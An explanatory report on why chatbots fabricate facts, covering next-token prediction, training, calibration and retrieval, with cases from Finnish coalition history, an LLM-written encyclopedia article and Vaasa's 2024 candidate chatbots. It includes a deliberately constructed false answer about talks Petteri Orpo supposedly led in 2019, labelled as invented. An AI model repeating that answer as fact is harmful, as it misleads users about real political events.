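# Why chatbots invent answers to factual questions: cases from Finnish political history and book authorship

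## How a chatbot comes to state something false

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer written questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. These systems are seldom wrong about famous facts, but when asked about obscure ones they sometimes give a name, date or title that fits the question and is false. Researchers usually call such an answer a hallucination. This report instead uses the term "fabrication" to mean a specific false statement that a model presents as known fact.

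### One token at a time

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model takes text and returns a probability for every token that might follow. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are one token, while the German *Trägheit* ("inertia") is three.

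A chatbot uses the same operation to answer a question. The textbook gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The chatbot joins the question to standing instructions from its developer, splits the combined text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through a neural network. The network produces a probability for each possible next token. The program chooses one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it reaches a token that marks the end of the answer.

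The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The little-known book is an imaginary history of a Finnish parish, which the training text mentions at most once.

| Text so far | Candidates for the next word |
|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? | Charles 0.90, The 0.05, Darwin 0.03 |
| The same, followed by "Charles" | Darwin 0.98, Robert 0.01 |
| Who wrote the parish history? | Matti 0.07, Juhani 0.06, Pekka 0.05, then hundreds of other names |
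| The same, followed by "Matti" | Virtanen 0.04, Korhonen 0.04, then thousands of other names |

For the parish history, the network has learned that a Finnish name should come next, but not which one. No name is much more probable than the others, but the program chooses one anyway. It then predicts a surname from the text that now includes that first name. The reader sees "Matti Virtanen" in the same tone as "Charles Darwin", without the low probabilities that might have served as a warning. A setting called temperature governs how often the program chooses a token other than the likeliest one, so the same question can produce Matti today and Pekka tomorrow.

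Researchers disagree about whether chatbots make false statements because they produce text word by word. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes false output as a natural result of how these models work and gives next-token prediction as its example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors come instead from training, when a model is fitted to the distribution of language. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and in their analysis a system that composed whole sentences at once could make the same errors.

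### What training puts in

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, developers feed the network text, mostly snapshots of the public web with books and Wikipedia added, and have it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The network learns facts as a by-product of this prediction, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, it completes "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" more accurately if its weights favour "Virginia Woolf".

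The result is a base model, which continues text and often fails to answer. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with sample responses. Next they train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, adjusting its weights to favour the better answer. Finally, they reward it for correct results in fields where a program can check them, such as mathematics.

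The pairs do not always favour the truth. In one pair reprinted in the textbook, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer begins "I don't really know", then falsely claims that Americans call all processed foods in bottles smoothies. It won because the alternative was a bare "Yes". In another pair, the preferred answer defines malaria and the rejected one admits to not knowing what it is. That preference is sensible, since the training text contains a great deal about malaria. Whether a model also learns to answer rather than admit ignorance when it has no basis for an answer will depend on the other pairs, and we can't tell from these two examples.

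Both stages treat fluency and truth differently, mainly because patterns of language recur more often than many facts do. Grammar recurs in every document, and so do the conventions of a genre: a reference article has a certain tone, a book has an author and a year, and a coalition government follows negotiations between parties. A given fact may appear in only one document. Kalai and colleagues compare spelling, which follows patterns that a network can learn from examples, with birthdays, which follow no pattern and so can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary. For facts of this kind, they proved that some guessing is to be expected of a pretrained model even when its training text contains no errors.

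False answers are hard for readers to notice when they are detailed, because people normally take detail as a sign of knowledge. A person who gives an exact title and year has usually looked them up, but a language model produces such details because the kind of text it is writing usually includes them.

### Four kinds of error

A chatbot's answer can be false in three ways besides fabrication. These look much the same on the screen but need different remedies.

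A model fabricates a fact when it has no firm information and produces something of the right form. *HAD* (2025) sorts errors into a detailed taxonomy and further distinguishes output that contradicts established knowledge from output that introduces things with no basis in reality. Attributing a real book to the wrong author would be an error of the first kind, and inventing a book would be one of the second. Both count as fabrications here, as long as the model supplied the false part itself.

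Some false answers are facts that have gone out of date. A model's training text ends at a cut-off date, so a model whose text ended in 2022 would name Sanna Marin as Finland's prime minister, although Petteri Orpo took office in June 2023. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) groups such answers with inventions, on the grounds that the model lacks the relevant information in both cases. The difference matters a lot to readers, because an outdated answer has a real source and they can correct it with a newer document.

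The third kind is the misreading of a supplied document, such as when a summary contains a claim absent from the original. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness, as opposed to factuality. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, measured it by giving five models questions together with Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, then running a separate program to flag unsupported words. With the smallest model, 7 per cent of the English answers contained at least one flagged word, against 60 per cent of the Icelandic ones. For one of the larger models, the figures were 1 and 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the flagging program may be less accurate in small languages, so the true gap could be narrower. Finnish was not among the four languages they evaluated.

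Finally, a model can repeat a falsehood that people wrote. TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, shows that models reproduce familiar misconceptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) concludes from this that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. Asking a question several times and comparing the answers will not catch a copied error if the model repeats it consistently. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces some of these errors, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

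The cases that follow mainly concern fabricated facts, but it is not always clear from a single false answer how the error arose. A wrong year may be a guess, a copy of somebody's typing error, or a figure that has since changed. The only way to tell these apart is to search for the source or look inside the model.

### Calibration, abstention and retrieval

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Jurafsky and Martin write without qualification that language models are poorly calibrated and use words like "definitely"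 when they are wrong. It helps to explain this claim that most people usually use models that have been through both stages. Even a well-calibrated model can give false answers. If it rightly gives each of ten possible authors a 10 per cent chance and then names one, it will be wrong nine times in ten.

The remedy for that situation is abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". A language model generates this reply as it does any other text, and only if training has made it probable enough. Most of the common tests of models discourage abstention because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help a model's score. But a model that abstains whenever it is less than certain withholds many answers that would have been right.

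Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use in its answer. The model still only predicts tokens, but some of them form a search command. Another program runs the search and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues predicting from there. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asks what device, other than the Apple Remote, controls the program that Apple designed the remote for. The model searches for the remote and finds that the program is Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails but returns similar titles. The model searches for one of these, "Front Row (software)", and finds the answer, the keyboard's function keys. If the search returns the right page, a model can give a fact that its training text never contained. It can also misread the page, so retrieval may replace a fabrication with an error of the third kind.

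### The dispute over words

Psychiatrists were among the first to object to the term "hallucination". In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for literature on one brain region and receiving five references. The first was a real study on a different topic, and three of the other four were untraceable. Emsley objected that hallucinations are false perceptions, whereas the chatbot had supplied "fabrications and falsifications". US rules on research misconduct use these terms for making up data and for distorting it.

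Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, agreed that "hallucination" wrongly implies perception. They proposed "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive, though they conceded that fewer people understand it. NIST adopted the term the following year, and Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, was still arguing for it in a medical journal. The term's weakness is that researchers have since given it incompatible technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the program's random choices. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reserves the term for wrong answers that persist whatever the seed.

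Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, granted that a model has no intentions but defended the word "lying" on the grounds that a blunt warning protects new users better than a correct term they have to look up. That may well be true, but "lying" accurately describes only some cases at best. *HACK* (2025) separates answers that conflict with a model's own internal information from answers that are simply untrue, and an invented author for a book on which the model has no information belongs in the second group. Others prefer "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for truth, but Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also applies that word to a chatbot's true statements, so it can't be used to pick out the false ones. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*,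 reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong model for these mistakes.

NIST records the complaint that "fabrication" humanises the system just as "hallucination" does, and *Confabulation* (2024) says that one merit of its own preferred term is that it does not suggest malice. This report uses "fabrication" without implying malice, as some research on invented sources already does. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* counts a citation as fabricated when no such work exists, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* applies the term to nonexistent documents while denying that the model intends to deceive. Used this way, the word describes the answer and leaves open what, if anything, goes on in a machine's mind. It also distinguishes invented facts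 from outdated, misread and copied ones, which "hallucination" often covers as well.

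## Invented episodes in the forming of Finnish governments

Finnish governments are formed through negotiations among several parties, and few people outside the country know who led which talks or why a party walked out. A chatbot's false account of such talks can therefore easily pass for a true one. To spot a false account, a reader needs to know how the process works and what happened in a few real cases.

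### From election to government

Under the constitution that took effect in 2000, Parliament elects the prime minister. No party has come close to a majority of seats since independence in 1917, so the parties first have to agree on a coalition. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Forming a new government*, the group that won the most seats invites the others to a meeting, where they choose someone to lead preliminary discussions. That person sends all the groups a list of questions and uses the replies to decide which groups to invite to the actual talks. In 2015, Juha Sipilä of the Centre Party sent out 15 questions, most of them about the economy.

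In the talks, the parties agree on the government's programme, the number of ministers and the division of ministries (Finland Abroad, *Formation of the government after the Finnish parliamentary elections*). For *Finland*, a chapter on the country's coalitions, Raunio drew on interviews with 11 politicians who had been through such talks. They said that up to 95 or 98 per cent of the time was spent on policy. Each party must then approve the result under its own rules, as The Nomad Today reported during the 2019 negotiations.

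After that, the President hears from the Speaker and the parliamentary groups and gives Parliament the name of a candidate for prime minister. The candidate needs more than half of the votes cast to be elected. If the first candidate falls short, Parliament votes on a second under the same rule. If the second also falls short, Parliament holds another open vote, and whoever gets the most votes wins. The President then appoints the winner as a formality.

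### Four real formations

In 1987, under the old constitution, the president still had the final say. The Centre Party and the conservative National Coalition were ready to govern together, but President Mauno Koivisto overruled them and indicated that the National Coalition should join the Social Democrats instead. Harri Holkeri of the National Coalition then formed the first government based on those two parties. Raunio counts this as the last time a president intervened.

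The 2011 government formation was the messiest of recent decades. The populist Finns Party had won 19.1 per cent of the vote, 15 points more than four years earlier. Jyrki Katainen, whose National Coalition had come first, began six-party talks, which broke down in early June. The Centre Party then agreed to join new talks, but the Green League pulled out the same day, citing its election result. Katainen then formed a government of the original six parties. The Finns Party stayed in opposition because it would not commit to further bailouts of eurozone countries.

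In 2019 the Social Democrats won 40 seats, the Finns Party 39 and the National Coalition 38. Antti Rinne, the Social Democratic leader, led the talks and formed a government with the Centre Party, the Green League, the Left Alliance and the Swedish People's Party. It took office on 6 June. Rinne resigned that December, after the Centre Party lost confidence in him over a dispute at the state postal company, and Sanna Marin took over with the same five parties.

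Petteri Orpo formed a government in 2023 after the National Coalition won the election. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the talks began on 2 May and the new government replaced Marin's on 20 June. Orpo's coalition partners were the Finns Party, the Swedish People's Party and the Christian Democrats.

### The talks that Orpo never led

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Why did the government talks that Petteri Orpo led before 2023 fail?" The question has a false premise, because Orpo had led no such talks. The largest party customarily leads these talks, and Orpo became chair of the National Coalition only in 2016. The only parliamentary election between then and 2023 was in 2019, when his party came third and Rinne, a Social Democrat, led the talks. The Social Democrats were still in charge when Marin replaced Rinne.

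The following answer is a constructed example and does not come from a transcript of any chatbot:

> The talks broke down in June 2019. Orpo had tried to bring six parties together, but the Green League withdrew because of its poor election result, and the Finns Party refused to support further eurozone bailouts. Antti Rinne then took over and formed a five-party government with the Centre Party.

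Almost every detail here belongs to some real event. The question already contains Orpo, the talks and their failure, so a model that accepts this premise only has to predict a date and a reason. The year 2019 is a likely choice because Orpo led the National Coalition in that election and the party ended up in opposition. Accounts of failed talks normally name the month they ended and the party that left. June, the six parties, the Green League's departure and the bailouts all come from Katainen's troubles in 2011, the best-known for a National Coalition leader. The answer then has to connect Orpo's failure to the government Finland actually had, so it ends with a true statement about Rinne's coalition. A real model might reach the same answer another way, but each of these steps is a likely continuation of the words before it.

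A reader who looked up the dates would notice that something was wrong. Rinne's government took office on 6 June 2019, which leaves almost no time for Orpo's talks to have collapsed that month. The Green League also gained seats that year. For a reader who doesn't know the dates, the true ending makes the rest more believable.

A correct answer would first say that the premise is false. Orpo led no government talks before 2023, when his talks produced a government, and Rinne led the talks in 2019. The chatbot could add that the user may be thinking of Katainen in 2011. Answering "I don't know" would be better than inventing an answer, but the user would still believe that the talks they had asked about took place.

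### Experiments with false premises

Two experiments by linguists at Bielefeld University resemble this example because both concern party politics in a country governed by coalitions. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) used a German voting guide that gave parties' stated positions on 38 proposals. They wrote 882 questions that assumed a party held a position it did not, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models each question three times, and seven people classified the answers. GPT-4o went along with the false premise in 41.4 per cent of its answers and rejected it in 38.1 per cent, while the rest were unclear.

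Missing knowledge explains some of GPT-4o's failures but far from all of them. When the researchers asked directly whether each party held each position, the model got 76.5 per cent of the questions right. Even for positions on which it answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the false premise three times out of three for only 52.7 per cent of the loaded questions. GPT-4o was also better at confirming true statements (89.5 per cent right) than at denying false ones (63.6 per cent), which the researchers compare with people's reluctance to contradict each other.

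In the companion experiment the premise was an event, as in the Orpo question. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) used 1,104 questions about politicians who had supposedly been active at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o did much better this time and rejected 84.1 per cent of the premises, against 15.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 2.4 per cent for Mistral 7B. It accepted 18.1 per cent of the premises in which the politician did something ordinary, such as giving a speech, but only 1.9 per cent of those with an unlikely activity, such as karaoke. The Orpo question is probably among the harder ones, because party leaders ordinarily lead government talks.

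GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six of these newer models on about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning switched on, the models left 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged (32 per cent for GPT-5 mini). When the wording was most demanding, they left 37 to 70 per cent unchallenged. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 per cent. The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, nearly always where the user had asked for a text that argued the claim. A language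 model wrote most of the questions, so the rates may be somewhat different for real users' questions.

Wording also matters when a question is about something that does not exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 plausible new ones, including 3,567 names of elections, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. The six fairly small models they tested failed to abstain 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. Overall failure rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. However, the models that were most cautious about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

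The differences between companies suggest that developers can train a model to question what a user takes for granted. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, publishes results for 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary. The share of answers that clearly objected ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three judges, scored highest, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent. Reasoning lowered the scores of several model families, whereas Sathyanathan and colleagues measured small gains from it. But the tasks are different. A model can recognise an incoherent question from the words alone, while the Orpo question is coherent, and objecting to it requires knowledge of who led the talks in 2019.

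A developer could instead have the chatbot check every premise before it answers, but Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that this can lead it to reject true premises. In one test they gave Gemini 3 Flash web search and had it judge the premises of simple factual questions. It caught 93.7 per cent of the false premises but accepted only 76.3 per cent of the true ones. The researchers also read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. At these rates, in 1,000 questions the model would catch about 122 of 130 false premises but wrongly reject about 206 of 870 true ones. In the researchers' overall comparison, answering the question without checking its premises first gave the best results. A sample of 100 is small, however, and they expect false premises to be more common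 in fields such as medicine, where checking would help more often.

### An encyclopedia article by GPT-5 mini

A model can also get Finnish politics wrong when nobody has misled it. GPT-5 mini wrote the article *Finnish Government (1917–present)* without retrieval for LLMpedia, an encyclopedia made entirely by language models. The table compares some of the article's claims with the record, mostly as Raunio gives it.

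| Claim in the article | The record | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents such as Kekkonen influenced the forming of governments, while modern practice rests on Parliament | Presidents dominated the process from the 1950s to the late 1980s | Right, but gives no date for the change |
| Parties "often" negotiate after an election | A majority government needs at least three parties | Vague |
| Coalition agreements allocate the ministries | Parties do share out ministries in the talks, but the published programme covers only policy | Misleading |
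| The allocation extends to the Tax Administration and the Immigration Service | Both are agencies, and the parties do not bargain over posts outside the cabinet | Wrong |
| Esko Aho led a grand coalition | Aho led a centre-right government with 57.5 per cent of the seats | Wrong |
| Risto Ryti's wartime cabinets were minority governments | Both had broad majorities | Wrong |
| Caretaker governments followed Aho's | Paavo Lipponen's five-party coalition followed, with 72.5 per cent of the seats | Wrong |

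The last three errors all come from one sentence about types of coalition, where GPT-5 mini had to attach particular names to general categories. The categories are real, as Finland has had minority cabinets and, since 1945, six caretaker cabinets, the last in 1975. The passage on how governments form has fewer errors, largely because it contains few specific claims. It omits the list of questions and Parliament's vote on the prime minister. The article names Katainen, Rinne, Marin and Orpo as heads of government but describes none of their negotiations, and it doesn't mention Holkeri.

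To make the encyclopedia, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then on the subjects it had linked to, and so on until there were about a million articles. They checked a sample by having another model split each article into up to ten claims and compare these with outside evidence. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4 per cent of GPT-5 mini's claims, contradicted 1.2 per cent and left 30.5 per cent undecided. A follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), breaks the figures down by distance from the starting article. The evidence supported 94 per cent of claims one link away but only 56 per cent six links away. The contradicted share never rose above 2 per cent at any distance.

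Saeed and Razniewski describe the main problem as missing information in the sources rather than error by the model. The figures do not establish that, and elsewhere in the paper they grant that an undecided claim may be either obscure knowledge or a plausible invention. Reference works seldom list what a politician did not do. If GPT-5 mini had written that Orpo's talks collapsed in 2019, a page about Orpo might well have contained nothing to contradict it, and the claim would have counted as undecided. The 1.2 per cent error rate is therefore best read as a minimum. If every undecided claim were false, the rate would be nearly 32 per cent, and the true rate presumably lies between the two. The researchers also warn that some articles may describe subjects that do not exist.

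### Why rare facts go wrong

Many facts about the history of Finnish cabinets appear in only a few texts. Raunio counts 48 cabinets between 1945 and 2016, excluding caretaker cabinets, and among West European countries only Italy had more. Nearly all of them were coalitions, and each had its own division of ministries and its own list of parties that stayed out. Newspapers reported most of this in Finnish and Swedish, for a population of about five million. The names of prime ministers recur in many languages, but the reason a party left the talks on a particular day may appear in only a few news reports. The language of the question may also matter. Some episodes have no settled account to learn from. Raunio, for example, found it hard to establish the exact order of events in 2011 even after interviewing politicians.

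In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) measured how much repetition helps. They could do this because they trained the models themselves, using English Wikipedia to train eight small ones. For each fact in a test, they counted the sentences that mentioned both of the things it connects, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models had to pick the true statement from a list of alternatives. They were right 26 to 33 per cent of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89 per cent of the time on more frequent facts.

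The researchers also fitted a curve to the results. If x is the number of sentences, the probability of a correct answer is

1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α expresses how quickly a model learns from repetition. For the best of the eight, α was 0.12. The formula then gives 12 per cent for a fact that appears in no sentence, 33 per cent for one that appears in 9, 49 per cent for 99 and 62 per cent for 999. Each tenfold increase removes only about a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve runs well below the measured accuracy for the most frequent facts, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the exact rates.

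This may not hold for a chatbot. The largest of the eight models had 432 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and none of them could abstain. A sentence that mentions two things may also say nothing about how they are connected. Larger models in the experiment did better on rare facts than smaller ones of the same design. But *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that a considerable gap between common and rare facts remains as models grow. This fits Kalai and colleagues' proof about facts that occur only once.

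Training partly explains the gap. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a fact adjusts a model's weights, on average, in proportion to how often it occurs. For a rare fact, favouring a common, generic continuation can often reduce the model's prediction error more than learning the right name. *PretrainRL* (2026) adds that common facts can crowd out rare ones of the same kind, making the false answer more probable than the true one. If that is right, the many reports of Katainen's difficulties in 2011 would make that year's parties and disputes more likely to appear in an answer about any other National Coalition leader.

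The Orpo question is also difficult because it depends on something that did not happen. In 2019 newspapers reported that Rinne was leading the talks and had no reason to add that Orpo was not. A model has to infer this from Rinne's role and the custom that the largest party leads. Jung and Gonen found that models treat invented things much as they treat rare real ones, and they propose using invented things to study rare real ones. This similarity would also help explain why a model can describe talks that never happened as readily as talks that only a few newspapers covered.

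## Chatbots posing as candidates in Finland's 2024 presidential election

A chatbot can also give a false account of what a living politician thinks. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Vaasa put nine chatbots online, each answering as one of the nine candidates for president of Finland. The country had joined NATO nine months earlier. The real candidates all wanted to keep sending military aid to Ukraine and were reluctant to pursue dialogue with Russia. *Finlandised electobots and the distortion of collective political memory* (Pelevina, Sihvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chatbots still spoke of neutrality and of dialogue with Russia.

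### Building the nine candidates

The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper describes a prompt, text placed before the user's question, that told GPT-4 whom to play and what that person believed. It sometimes says that the team "fine-tuned" the chatbots, but that term normally means training a model further. The candidates' biographies and basic values came from Wikipedia. Their positions on Russia, the war in Ukraine and other issues came from the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*'s voting advice application, a questionnaire that candidates answer before an election so that voters can compare the answers with their own.

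The software developers translated this material from Finnish into English. GPT-4 then sorted each candidate's material into themes, and the resulting summary became the basis of the prompt. Finnish-speaking social scientists joined only afterwards, to study the conversations. The team also limited replies to four or five lines.

The public could use the chatbots for about 56 hours during the first round of the election. The team recorded 1,047 conversations and discarded those in which the user had only logged in or typed a greeting, which left 757. These ranged from a few turns to several hundred lines. Many users set out to provoke the chatbots or make them fail, so the questions are probably not typical of what voters would ask a chatbot they relied on.

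### Neutrality after joining NATO

When one user asked about Russia, the chatbot called it a neighbour and "an important partner", but also expressed support for a tough line on Russian aggression in Ukraine. Asked what it would say to Vladimir Putin, it wrote a polite greeting about maintaining relations and an open discussion. Another user asked what the president should do if the United States and NATO wanted to launch missile strikes on Russia from Finnish territory. The chatbot began its reply by saying that Finland must maintain its neutrality, although Finland had given that up by joining NATO.

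The chatbots also brought up foreign policy unprompted. A user asked the one playing Alexander Stubb, who went on to win the election, whether it would drink sparkling wine and cheap brandy together or separately. It chose the way that "represents Finland's interests in international relations".

Pelevina and colleagues call the chatbots "Finlandised". During the Cold War, Finland remained independent but avoided offending the Soviet Union in its foreign policy, and people abroad called this Finlandisation. Official speeches emphasised friendship with the Soviet Union, so words like "dialogue" and "good neighbourly relations" can still remind Finns of a period that many older people remember with shame or anger.

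The label describes how the replies sound to a Finnish reader, but it may not explain why GPT-4 produced them. The researchers note that the same diplomatic phrases would suit many other conflicts and countries. GPT-4 may produce conciliatory language for any candidate asked about a hostile neighbour. The Vaasa experiment did not include simulated candidates from other countries, such as Estonia or Canada, for comparison. If they also recommended dialogue, Finland's Cold War history would probably have little to do with the replies.

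A simpler possible explanation for the reply about neutrality is that it was out of date rather than fabricated. Finland stayed out of military alliances for decades, so most writing about its foreign policy by 2024 described a country outside NATO. The training text of the first version of GPT-4 mostly ended in September 2021, eight months before Finland applied for membership. This would explain the reply if the chatbots used that version and their prompts did not stress that Finland was now a member. Later versions had newer training text, and the paper does not specify which version the team used.

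### How a condition disappeared

One candidate had said in the newspaper's questionnaire that dialogue with Russia might be possible, but only after the war. The chatbot playing that candidate left out the condition and stated its "belief in mutual dialogue with Russia", which made the candidate appear to support talks during the war.

The condition could have disappeared at three points:

1. The English translation may have weakened or omitted it.
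2. GPT-4 may have dropped it when sorting the answers into themes. A heading such as "dialogue with Russia" records the subject of an answer but not its conditions.
3. The prompt may have contained the condition, and the chatbot may have left it out of a short reply.

The chatbot may have accurately repeated a prompt that a faulty translation or summary had already made wrong, or it may have dropped the condition itself, misreading a document it had been given. Neither would be a fabrication in the sense used here, but either way, a real politician appeared to the user to hold a view that he or she had rejected.

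The researchers write that it is unclear whether such changes were hallucinations, resulted from too little human checking during translation and preparation, or came from the model working exactly as it should. The last explanation is reasonable, because a language model produces likely text and presidential candidates often say that they believe in dialogue. Comparing the candidate's Finnish answer with the English prompt and the reply would probably identify the cause, but the paper does not print the prompts and the data are not openly available.

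The study quotes a few conversations but does not count how many replies departed from the candidates' real positions, so the problem could have affected a handful of the 757 conversations or most of them. Measuring the error rate would require comparing every reply on an issue that the candidate had addressed in the questionnaire with the candidate's answer. The researchers acknowledge that they built the chatbots quickly, without test runs, and that more preparation could have made the replies more accurate. They also note that GPT-4 was already outdated when the paper appeared and that retrieval can now supply newer information.

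A similar problem arose when researchers had language models play members of the European Parliament to predict their votes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports that the models, especially when asked to reason, used real details of a politician's life in plausible arguments for a position the politician had not taken in the vote. The Vaasa chatbots also had real biographies in their prompts. Such details can make a false position more convincing, as the true ending does for the constructed answer about Orpo.

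### The 2026 follow-up

In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) studied three publicly available chatbots: ChatGPT, the Chinese DeepSeek and Le Chat from the French company Mistral. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they asked each one in Finnish, Swedish and English about climate policy, colonialism and NATO, to see which accounts of Nordic history the answers favoured. They did not score the answers for truthfulness or compare them with a fixed set of correct ones, so the study can't show how often the chatbots were wrong.

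By this time the chatbots treated Finland's NATO membership as a fact. ChatGPT described it as a natural continuation of earlier policy, and both ChatGPT and DeepSeek sometimes used official Finnish expressions such as "Russian aggression". This does not prove that the earlier problem has been solved, because the models were newer, did not have to play a candidate, and could in some cases search the web.

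The wording of a question still strongly affected the answers. When asked how NATO's growing presence undermined the security of Indigenous peoples, the chatbots mostly listed harms such as military construction and the loss of land. When asked how it improved their security, ChatGPT and Le Chat listed benefits, while DeepSeek's answers remained critical. Unlike the false premises in the German experiments, both premises here could be partly true, so accepting them was not necessarily an error.

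The chatbots also made some clear errors. DeepSeek frequently gave invented or inaccurate sources when it was not searching the web, though the researchers give no figure. ChatGPT and DeepSeek also misinterpreted the Finnish word *ilmastoestäminen*, "climate obstruction", which means efforts to block or delay action on climate change. They took it to mean obstructing climate change itself, which is nearly the opposite. The researchers solved the problem by adding the English term in brackets. The models evidently had the concept but did not connect it with the Finnish word, so the language of the question caused this error.

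### Fabrication in smaller languages

In April 2021 the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future questioned GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (Parliament of Finland, 2021) describes the hearing as probably the first of its kind in the world. In *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan kokeilu*, an expert statement on the experiment, Linturi (2021) warned that the answers had to be checked and could not be relied on.

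GPT-3 was trained on more text than is available in written Finnish. Linturi also argued in the statement that this need not put Finnish at much of a disadvantage, because a model learns concepts more or less independently of language and then connects each language's words to them. If that is right, a model should be able to give roughly the same facts whichever language a user writes in.

At first sight, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, provide strong evidence against this. FactNet is a collection that links 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, a free database of facts, to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers drew 2,000 facts from it, divided equally among dates, relationships, quantities and places, and put them as questions to two models from 2024 without web search. They grouped the results by the size of each language's Wikipedia:

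| Articles in that Wikipedia | Languages in the group | False answers, GPT-4o | False answers, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 71 | 22.4% | 27.8% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 94 | 35.7% | 39.2% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 151 | 44.1% | 48.3% |

The models declined to answer only 2 to 4 per cent of the questions. The difference between the groups may have little to do with the language of the questions, because the researchers built each one from the English name of a property and the title of the subject, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?" The groups may instead differ mainly in the facts they contain, since a village or a local politician documented in a small Wikipedia is likely to be obscure in every language. If so, the table is further evidence that models get rare facts wrong, but it is little evidence of whether they do worse when the question is in a small language.

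Finnish would be in the top group with English by this measure, because its Wikipedia has more than half a million articles.

The kinds of error are perhaps more relevant to Finnish political history. Of the false answers, 34 per cent confused related people or things with similar names, 28 per cent gave the wrong date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24 per cent distorted a number. The remaining 14 per cent included values with no clear source of confusion. Most of the errors thus resembled the mix-ups in the Orpo answer.

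MultiWikiQHalluA, the benchmark by Thoresen and Smart, comes closer to isolating the effect of language, because the models were given text containing the answer. Besides the large gap between English and Icelandic, the researchers found a smaller one between English and Danish, which has roughly as many speakers as Finnish. With the smallest model, 52 per cent of Danish answers contained at least one flagged word, compared with 17 per cent of German and 7 per cent of English answers. With the two largest models, the Danish figure fell to 8 or 9 per cent and the English one to between 1 and 3 per cent.

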